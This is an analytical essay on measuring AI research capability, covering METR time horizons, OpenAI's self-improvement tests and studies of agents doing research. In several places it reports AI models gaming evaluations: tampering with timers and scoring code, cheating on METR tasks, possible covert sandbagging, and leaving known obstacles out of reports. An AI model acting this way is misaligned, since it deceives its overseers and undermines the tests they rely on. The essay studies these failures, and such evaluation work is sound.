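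Thresholds like these are easier to interpret than a percentage because they refer to an amount of human work. Claude Opus 4 made the training code about three times as fast, which is less than a good engineer can do in a day. Within a year, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. That was 13 times the threshold, so the test could no longer rule out this level of skill.

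Speed-ups multiply, so two fourfold gains make the code 16 times as fast, and the model's 52-fold speed-up equals a little under three fourfold gains, not 13. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. If each fourfold gain took equally long, the whole improvement would take 11 to 23 hours. But later gains are usually harder to find than early ones, so it might take far longer, and some skilled people might never get there. The mark equates human hours only with a fourfold speed-up, so it doesn't show how long a person would need for a 52-fold one.

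The size of the speed-up also depends on how slow the original code was. Suppose the original program takes 52 minutes and the agent's version takes one. If Anthropic had started from a better program that took three minutes, the same final version would count as only three times as fast. Engineers have already spent years optimising the code that trains large models, so it has much less room for improvement.

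More importantly, the task removes most of the difficulties the engineer faced during the week. The agent knows which number to improve, can measure each change quickly, and loses almost nothing by trying a bad idea. It never has to decide whether a small anomaly is real or whether a result is too clean to trust. The speed-up is good evidence that a model can optimise code when it gets fast, reliable feedback. Anthropic did not treat it as evidence that the model could replace its researchers, and a survey of its staff about the same model suggested a much smaller uplift of about four times.

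### Scores that are too high

A model may pass a test because it has already seen the answers, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of its problems during training. This is hard to prevent because the issues and their fixes come from public code. OpenAI also reports that in one cybersecurity test, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability OpenAI had given it, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to break in. Private tests are safer, as long as the developer keeps them out of its own training data.

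Agents can also cheat, especially when the goal is to improve a number. When METR asked o3 to speed up a kernel, o3 tampered with the scoring code in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by making the timer record an implausibly short time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's software tasks that METR (2026) did not consider any of its measurements of the model robust. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, its estimate of the length of task that Sol could complete had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

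There is no neutral way to score a cheating attempt. If it counts as a success, the model gets credit for work it didn't do, but scoring it as a failure, as OpenAI does on PostTrainBench Lite, could hide the ability of a model that would have solved the task honestly had it been unable to cheat. The second error is more serious in a rule-out test, because it could lead a developer to rule out a capability the model has.

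A saturated test is useless even if every score on it is genuine. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* called the model the company's strongest agentic coding model to date. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on a set of internal coding tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person a median of 20 hours. But a commenter on the LessWrong discussion *GPT5.5 released* noticed that GPT-5.5 had hardly improved on the four self-improvement tests. It did about as well as GPT-5.4 on two, better on one and worse on another.

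The four tests had probably stopped measuring research skill reliably, since OpenAI soon dropped one for nearing saturation and another for containing impossible problems. Research skill might instead have stalled while coding skill kept improving, but that is less likely. Sol then scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on a new internal benchmark of self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

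### Scores that are too low

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found faulty graders. It examined 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the set. In at least 59.4% of these (82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set), the tests rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring details missing from the issue description. If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect engineer who had never seen the tests would score about 84%. Faulty tests could be much rarer among the other problems, because OpenAI chose to audit ones that looked suspicious.

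An OpenAI audit in 2026 also found faulty grading in SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on it in April. A judge can't use that score to rule anything out without knowing how many of the remaining 41.4% were real failures.

The same problem arises if a developer doesn't bring out its model's full ability. Doing so is called elicitation, and it includes giving the model good tools and instructions, training it for the task and allowing it more time or computing power. For example, o3-mini did badly at reproducing employees' code changes, but OpenAI suspected that it had misunderstood the instructions and the format for using its tools. If so, the low score underestimated its programming ability. In February 2026, Anthropic found that an experimental scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, raised Claude Opus 4.6's speed-up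 on the kernel task to 427 times, more than double its result with the standard scaffold.

OpenAI says it tries several methods of elicitation and that its scores are still only a lower bound on what a model can do. This makes the scores awkward to use in a rule-out test, because showing that a model falls below a mark requires an upper bound. Astra's 78.05% on research debugging means it can fix at least that share of the bugs under some conditions. With a better scaffold or more time, it might fix 90%.

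In biology, OpenAI calculates an upper bound for one source of error. Its models refuse some dangerous questions, so it also reports what the score would be if every refusal counted as correct. On one set of questions about laboratory work, this raised Astra's score from 63.33%, below the 80% pass mark, to 90%. There is no such simple adjustment for a weak scaffold or a short time limit, because nobody knows how well the model would have done with a better scaffold or more time. On PostTrainBench Lite, for example, OpenAI cut the time from ten hours to five, and a model that fails in five hours might succeed with more time.

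A model could also underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, and OpenAI's tests suggest that it could not reliably catch Astra doing so covertly.

### When a model passes everything

Suppose Astra's successor fixes 40 of the 41 bugs and passes every other test in the suite. A judge could then conclude that the model can do short, well-specified research tasks about as well as a good engineer. The tests would no longer be evidence that the model is below High, but they would not show that it has reached High.

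Passing five tests is stronger evidence than passing one, but how much stronger depends on how different the tests are. In the earlier example, a single pass raised the chance from 30% to 46%. Passing five independent tests would raise it to 93%. If every model that passed one test also passed the other four, the chance would stay at 46%. OpenAI's five tests are probably closer to the second case, because they all involve code, a clear goal and a result that a grader can check. None of them covers choosing which anomaly to investigate or telling a researcher that an expensive run should stop.

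The judge could still treat the model as High to be cautious. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 in cybersecurity, and it treats Astra as High in biology after the model passed three of four tests. Doing the same for self-improvement would require little more of OpenAI. High in that category requires only tight security, which a model like Astra already needs because of its hacking ability. A company whose threshold required it to delay development would find this harder and would have more reason to look for a test that the model still fails.

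Developers can build harder tests, but these take time and don't stay useful for long. Anthropic's models went from failing its training-code task to passing it by a wide margin in 11 months, and OpenAI replaced most of its suite after little more than a year under version 2 of its framework. A developer that waits until a model passes every test before building the next suite may have no working test for the following model.

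Without a working test, evaluators have to use other evidence. When cheating spoiled its measurements of Sol, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. This reasoning works well when a threshold is far above what current models can do, but it is much weaker for High, because a model only slightly better than the last one could cross it.

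## Why reliable work over several days is harder

None of OpenAI's five tests follows an agent through several days of linked work, in which an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the project 8% of the time (0.95^50). At 99% a step, it will succeed 61% of the time. To succeed 80% of the time, it can make only about one mistake in 225 steps.

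A short test would hardly distinguish the 95% agent from the 99% agent. On 40 separate steps, they would get about 38 and 40 right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But over 50 linked steps, the better agent succeeds nearly eight times as often. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on a short test and still be a poor research engineer.

Real work is more forgiving than this, because people catch many of their own mistakes. If the 95% agent noticed and fixed four out of five of its errors, only 1% of its steps would leave an uncorrected error, and it would do as well as the 99% agent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, attributes recent progress on long tasks mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes.

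### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate. The tasks in the original suite ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each task is self-contained and has a clear standard of success that a computer can check.

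METR measures a task's length by paying professionals to do it with much the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. In the original study, people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to a review on emptysqua.re. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two hours and eight hours average to four hours rather than five. It estimates the length of tasks that lack reliable timings.

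METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

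A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

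### From half the time to four times in five

A researcher can't rely on an assistant that fails half the time, so the 80% horizon is a better guide to whether a model is near the High threshold. It can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than a constant risk of failure would produce. If an agent had the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of success would halve each time the task grew longer by one 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. Its measured 80% horizon is less than a third of that.

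The likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model, as they did for GPT-5. Some half-hour tasks contain something the model can't do, which lowers its success rate on short tasks, while some very long tasks are easy for it. Its curve is therefore flatter than it would be if the risk of failure were constant. For a 24-hour task, the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 28% chance of success, while a constant risk gives about 3%. The low 80% horizon is a sign of uneven ability as well as of errors that build up over time.

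The engineer took about three working days, or 24 hours of skilled work, to find and fix the restart bug. The table shows how long a model's 50% horizon must be for it to succeed at a 24-hour job 80% of the time. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR's results, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Basis for the ratio | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 50% horizon needed for the 24-hour job |
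|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure | – | – | 0.32 | 75 hours |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 110 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 132 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 257 hours |

With the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons as Opus 4.5, a model would need a 50% horizon of more than six 40-hour weeks to do a three-day job with 80% reliability. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by only about a third, so the 50% horizon alone greatly overstated how quickly agents were becoming dependable.

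But the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon isn't always 0.09. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates over the longer run, and the 80% horizon has since caught up somewhat. A chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. The ratio is 0.25 if the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, but still 0.09 if it is 43 hours.

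The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 is near the top of the 2-to-30-minute range, so its low ratio may partly reflect the mix of short tasks in the suite.

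In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus objects that a graph with a success threshold of only 50% "does not address reliable performance". This goes too far, since a model with a longer 50% horizon generally has a longer 80% horizon too, but he is right that nobody has comparable figures for 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty grader, even a perfect agent will appear only 99% reliable.

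### What makes research different from a long exam

Even a model with a 257-hour horizon on METR's suite might not be a dependable research engineer, because the suite leaves out much of what makes research difficult. METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than most paid work, and found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite.

Exam candidates are told what to do, but nobody had told the engineer in the restart bug example to look for a fault in the data-loading code. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that goals can also change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

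That disagreement is possible because research has no set of known answers to check results against. METR needs tasks that a computer can score, which favours problems with one recognisable solution. When METR instead had people judge agents' work as a whole, the agents performed substantially worse. A colleague might refuse to merge code that passes every test, perhaps because it is hard to maintain or solves a slightly different problem from the one that mattered.

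Feedback is also slower and more expensive in research. An agent fixing ordinary software can run the tests, read the error and try again within a minute. The engineer's ablations ran overnight on chips that other people wanted, so testing ten careless guesses would have taken her ten nights. According to METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, few of the longer tasks require using a scarce resource sparingly, and very few penalise mistakes. Both differences favour agents, which can try things much faster than people but often choose less carefully what to try.

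Mistakes are hardest to notice when nothing visibly fails, as when the engineer's ablations all ran correctly but pointed to the wrong conclusion. An agent also has to report its doubts, or the researcher will build on unsound work. Zvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's tests in November 2026 found both GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for self-improvement.

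An engineer must also know when to give up, because a research idea may be false and no error message will show it. After two days without a result, the engineer has to judge whether a third day is worth the time and computing power. Tasks in a test suite, by contrast, normally have solutions, so an agent is right to keep trying. Developers find it hard to train an agent to judge when to stop, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded.

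METR tried to test some of this judgement in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design a new evaluation for AI models, which METR's researchers then scored. The staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result bears directly on the threshold. The philosophy result is weaker evidence, since someone can be a competent engineer without being good at philosophy.

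OpenAI's researchers report a similar gap. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that they think they are still better than AI at choosing which ideas deserve attention, although one pre-training specialist doubts this will last. People may overrate a skill that keeps them employed, but the gap also appears in METR's tests, where the people involved had less reason to overrate their own abilities.

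Another difference is that METR times people who are new to the project. A contractor might spend six hours learning the codebase and two hours making a change, while a member of the team would need only the two hours. METR advises readers to think of its tasks as work for a new hire or a freelancer. So a model with an eight-hour horizon might replace only a couple of hours of an experienced engineer's work. Naam mentions estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold. This difference may help explain why agents at OpenAI completed only an estimated 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, when the best models had much longer horizons on METR's suite.

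### People and agents on RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared people and agents directly on seven research engineering problems. One is to speed up a kernel, and another is to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run. Each problem starts from working but poor code, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution scores 1. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. Its agents ran on the leading models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

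The ranking depended on how much time each side had:

| Total time per problem | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored about twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they were far ahead while the experts were still reading the code. After that, the agents gained little from extra time because they tended to try variations on the same idea, while the experts kept learning from their experiments. The agents would therefore have looked better than the experts at research engineering in a two-hour test and worse in a 32-hour test.

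In its longest comparison of people and agents, METR divided each side's 32 hours into separate attempts and counted the best score. People made several eight-hour attempts, and agents made many shorter ones. The comparison therefore measured how much each side gained from additional fresh starts, not whether anyone could sustain one line of work for four days.

The 2024 ranking no longer applies to the best agents. METR now includes RE-Bench problems in its time-horizon suite, where Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, compared with the eight hours each expert had. Agents probably now outperform people on many eight-hour problems like these, where they have a score to improve and can check it at any time. A model could do extremely well on such problems and still produce evaluations that METR's staff would not use.

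### The 2026 readings, and how far to trust them

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails, and by 2026 it was running out of those. The version of the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January contains 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

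The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than a week and a half of full-time work. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of five is little help in judging whether a model can work reliably for several days.

Cheating made the problem worse. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of its tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. R&D World gives the three results that METR obtained by treating those attempts in different ways:

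| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure, which is METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |

The choice matters so much because Sol cheated on several of the longest tasks, which determine where the curve crosses 50%. If those attempts count as failures, the curve crosses 50% within the suite's range of task lengths. If they count as successes, the curve stays above 50% throughout that range, and the horizon becomes an extrapolation to lengths METR never tested. Throwing the attempts out avoids both assumptions but, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, discards data from some of the most informative tasks.

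Under METR's usual rule, Sol matched Opus 4.6 and trailed Mythos Preview. Under the most generous rule, it could do work that would take a person nearly seven weeks, slightly more than the 257 hours in the earlier example. Neither figure shows whether Sol could reliably do a three-day job, because the high one counts cheating in Sol's favor and the low one may understate what Sol could do without cheating.

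The problem is growing. A few months earlier, GPT-5.4's horizon was 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours if cheating counted as success, Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. The gap was a little over twofold, while Sol's is at least 24-fold. Cheating also matters for the threshold, because an engineer who rigs the measurements whenever a project gets difficult isn't a reliable assistant, however capable she is.

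METR's November update added more open-ended tasks, and others that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. The new tasks should let METR measure stronger models, but their lengths are estimates, so some of the old uncertainty remains. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

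If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and the doubling continues, a model released about ten months after Astra would reach 257 hours. If the risk of failure is constant, 75 hours would be enough, and a model released only about three months after Astra would reach that. The assumed ratio between the two horizons therefore changes the forecast by more than half a year. Both dates apply only to clean tasks.

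The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR had consistently timed unusually fast or slow people, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the trend, and the public data are not enough to check this.

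### People fail too

METR's professionals also failed some of its tasks, but METR doesn't count those failures when it estimates a task's length. If ten people try a task, five finish in four hours and five give up, METR records it as a four-hour task, even though a typical professional can't be relied on to finish it in that time. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The correction is fair but small compared with the gap between a 50% and an 80% horizon.

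The threshold also shouldn't require an agent to succeed at everything. Good engineers abandon projects, miss deadlines and introduce bugs, but they remain useful because they usually know when they are stuck and say so early enough for someone to help. An agent that finished 70% of three-day jobs and reported honestly on the rest could be a better assistant than one that finished 80% and claimed to have finished them all. Time horizons count a failure the same way whether or not the agent reports it.

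Companies can also try to make up for unreliable agents by using more of them. If an agent succeeds half the time, three independent attempts will produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. Agents are fast, and the computing for an extra attempt at a coding task often costs less than a skilled person's time. This is the best argument that a model could reach High well before its 80% horizon reaches three days.

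However, attempts by the same model are not independent. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always solves a third, never solves a third and sometimes solves the rest. If it solves each task in the last group half the time, a single attempt succeeds 50% of the time, and three attempts raise this only to 62.5%. Even unlimited attempts can't get past 67%, because the model never solves the remaining third. A different model might solve some of those tasks if its weaknesses are different.

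Retries also require someone or something to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose an automated checker accepts every correct answer, but also accepts one wrong answer in five. If the agent is right half the time and keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, the accepted answer is right 83% of the time. If a harder task reduces the agent's success rate to 10%, this falls to 36%. Allowing more attempts doesn't help, because each one may produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Harder work therefore needs a more accurate checker, but harder research is usually more difficult to check.

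Parallel agents are most useful when a job divides into separate parts. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 agents could each do one. Its long tasks are typically more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. With enough chips for all their experiments, fifty agents could have tested fifty explanations for the gap in the engineer's training run, but one of them would still have had to think of restarts before any could test their effect.

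A researcher can instead split a long job into short pieces and check each one. If a 24-hour job becomes eight three-hour pieces that must all be right, an agent working without checks needs about a 97% chance of getting each piece right to finish the whole job 80% of the time. The agent can be less reliable if a person checks its work. Checking each piece for thirty minutes would take the researcher four hours in total, which is worthwhile for three days of work if she catches most of the errors and the agent can fix them.

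That bargain depends on errors being visible within a single piece of work. In the restart bug example, a sensible piece would have been "run the ablations and report whether any of them shows the gap." An agent could have done this perfectly on Monday night, and a researcher who spent half an hour on Tuesday checking its code and results would have found nothing wrong, even though stopping there would have been a mistake.

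## Giving a model a whole research project

To find out when an agent would stop working on a research problem, a tester has to give it the whole problem, from the first suspicion to the final report, and let it work alone. Few tests do this because long projects are expensive to run and hard to grade.

The tester first has to pick a project. If the agent replicates a published paper, the tester knows what the results should look like. But somebody has already chosen the question and shown that the method works, and the agent may have seen the paper in training. An unpublished question avoids both problems but leaves the tester with no published answer to check the agent's results against.

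The work also needs a grader. A computer can measure a number, such as a program's speed, easily and consistently, but many research projects have no such number. A rubric, a detailed list of requirements, covers more but catches only the faults its writer foresaw. An expert can catch the others but may need days. Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review. As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If reviewers accept one weak paper in five, ten weak submissions have an 89% chance of at least one acceptance.

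### Replicating published papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, measured how well agents could replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to write all the code themselves, without seeing the authors' version, and had one chip and up to 12 hours for each paper. The testers then reran the code on a clean machine, which made it harder for an agent to earn credit by typing in the expected numbers.

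Each paper's rubric is a tree that divides the main results into smaller and smaller requirements, until a grader can mark each one as met or not. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these small requirements in total. Some are met if the agent wrote the right code, some if the code ran, and some if the results matched the paper. The score is a weighted average, so if one result counts twice as much as another, an agent that fully replicates the first and gets halfway on the second scores 83%.

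Partial credit makes the scores easy to misread, because an agent can earn a lot of it for code that never produces the paper's results. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a version that graded only the code, but 24.4% on the full test.

The best model in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Eight people who had or were studying for machine learning doctorates tried four of the papers, with three people on each. The testers let the best of the three continue after the first week. After 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% on three of the papers, while o1 scored 26.6% on the same three. The people could use AI assistants.

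On PaperBench, as in METR's RE-Bench, the agent's early lead didn't last. o1 gained little after its first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. PaperBench is better evidence about long projects because the people kept developing the same attempt for 48 hours, while METR's 32-hour comparison combined separate shorter attempts.

Most of the models also stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. When the testers removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1 overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

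These scores are from April 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, which Kirgis and colleagues find can reproduce published research far better than models could two years ago. A newer test, in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), gives agents an hour and one chip per task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best among the standard coding agents, but the tasks still left plenty of room for improvement. Every agent did worse on more recent papers. One suggested reason is that the models' training data contained less about those papers, in which case their scores on older papers partly reflect memory. Another is that newer papers use more computing power, so an agent has to work out how to shrink the experiments without spoiling them.

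### Pursuing an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues avoided the memory problem by using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credit for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

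The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software running the agents, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for more readable drafts. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 1 out of 6 and the other 2.

The paper that scored 1 was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. The agent had to use the model's inner workings to design an alarm that would go off when new data had changed enough to make the predictions worse. It tested a few internal signals, found none that worked well enough, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent proposed another alarm that used only the model's predictions, but Nguyen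 found that it largely copied earlier methods. This alarm beat two rivals on artificial changes to the data but did much worse on real changes, where the agent hadn't compared it with those rivals.

The other paper asked whether a language model's personality can be divided into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The agent picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", and its results didn't hold when it tried ten. It measured each trait mostly by counting words typical of that trait, but it had just trained the model on text full of those words, so a high count might show only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. The main result was that changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique that adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. The reviewer, David Africa, called the choice of experiments "bizarre". Both papers also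 ran over the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

Both agents had plenty of time to do better, and each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. The TabPFN agent gave up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. The other agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less. The TabPFN agent took a few weak results as proof that there was nothing to find, whereas the engineer in the restart bug example looked for a cause her experiments had missed when she got a clean result that didn't fit.

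To check whether the problem was specific to one model or its software, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding software. Sol failed in much the same way. Its experiments were too small, it contributed nothing new, and its draft had badly formatted figures. Unlike Opus 4.8, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. But it found a real dataset with the right kind of change, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. The check covered only one of the two projects, and developers have released stronger models since.

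Some of the test's design may have hurt the agents. They had to produce a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative claim. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. However, the reviewers describe specific faults, and some of the study's other findings are favourable to AI. Nine of 11 coauthors surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but this didn't happen.

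The study is mixed evidence on whether the agents meet OpenAI's High threshold. Choosing a publishable angle is mainly a scientist's job, and the agents could do the engineering. But they also fell short on things a good engineer would do, which were noticing that an experiment was too small to settle the question, following written instructions and using the time available. A researcher who checked in for half an hour a day might have corrected many of these mistakes. The test didn't allow that, so it measured whether an agent could replace a researcher on a project rather than assist one.

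### When there is a score to improve

Agents running on the same model, Opus 4.8, did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study involving Anthropic that was published the same month. The agents' task was to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models. The misbehaviours included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and obeying disguised harmful requests.

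Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The score combined three to five public tests. For each test, it measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

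If the original model scored 40% and the trained one 70%, the method closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten failures, and their top methods also improved results on tests the agents hadn't seen. The improvement was often partial. On sycophancy, for example, two runs with the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

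Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $130 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, compared with $1,200 for a researcher paid for the full eight hours.

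Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw a score and couldn't improve their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of two points, the top one would look about five points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. It is fair to conclude that many attempts with feedback beat a few careful ones without it.

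| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Goal | A publishable answer to an open question | A higher score on several tests |
| Time | Six days | Up to 48 hours |
| Feedback during the work | Written reviews from AI tools | A score after every attempt |
| Final judge | Researchers who had studied the same question | Public tests, hidden tests and automated audits |
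| Outcome | Two rejections | Improvement on all ten failures |

The clear score probably explains much of the difference, because it reduces the need for judgement. An agent doesn't have to judge for itself when to abandon an approach if the leaderboard shows another agent's method doing better. Bad ideas also matter less when each wastes only half an hour. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also started a fresh session for every attempt, with notes on what they had tried, so they had less chance to lose track of their instructions.

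People had already made the rest of the judgments, choosing which failures to study and checking that the tests measured them. This mattered a lot because when agents worked on a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. In Kirgis and colleagues' projects, the agents also had to decide what to measure, and they did it badly.

The two studies also differ in their standards for success. Beating an untrained model is easier than satisfying a NeurIPS reviewer, who expects something new. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published approach. But an AI judge rated their winning methods on sycophancy and power seeking about as novel as the human ideas. In 30 runs that began with a human idea, the agents did about as well as in 30 where they chose their own direction.

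Some work inside AI companies does have a clear score. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, so the two versions may differ more in other respects.

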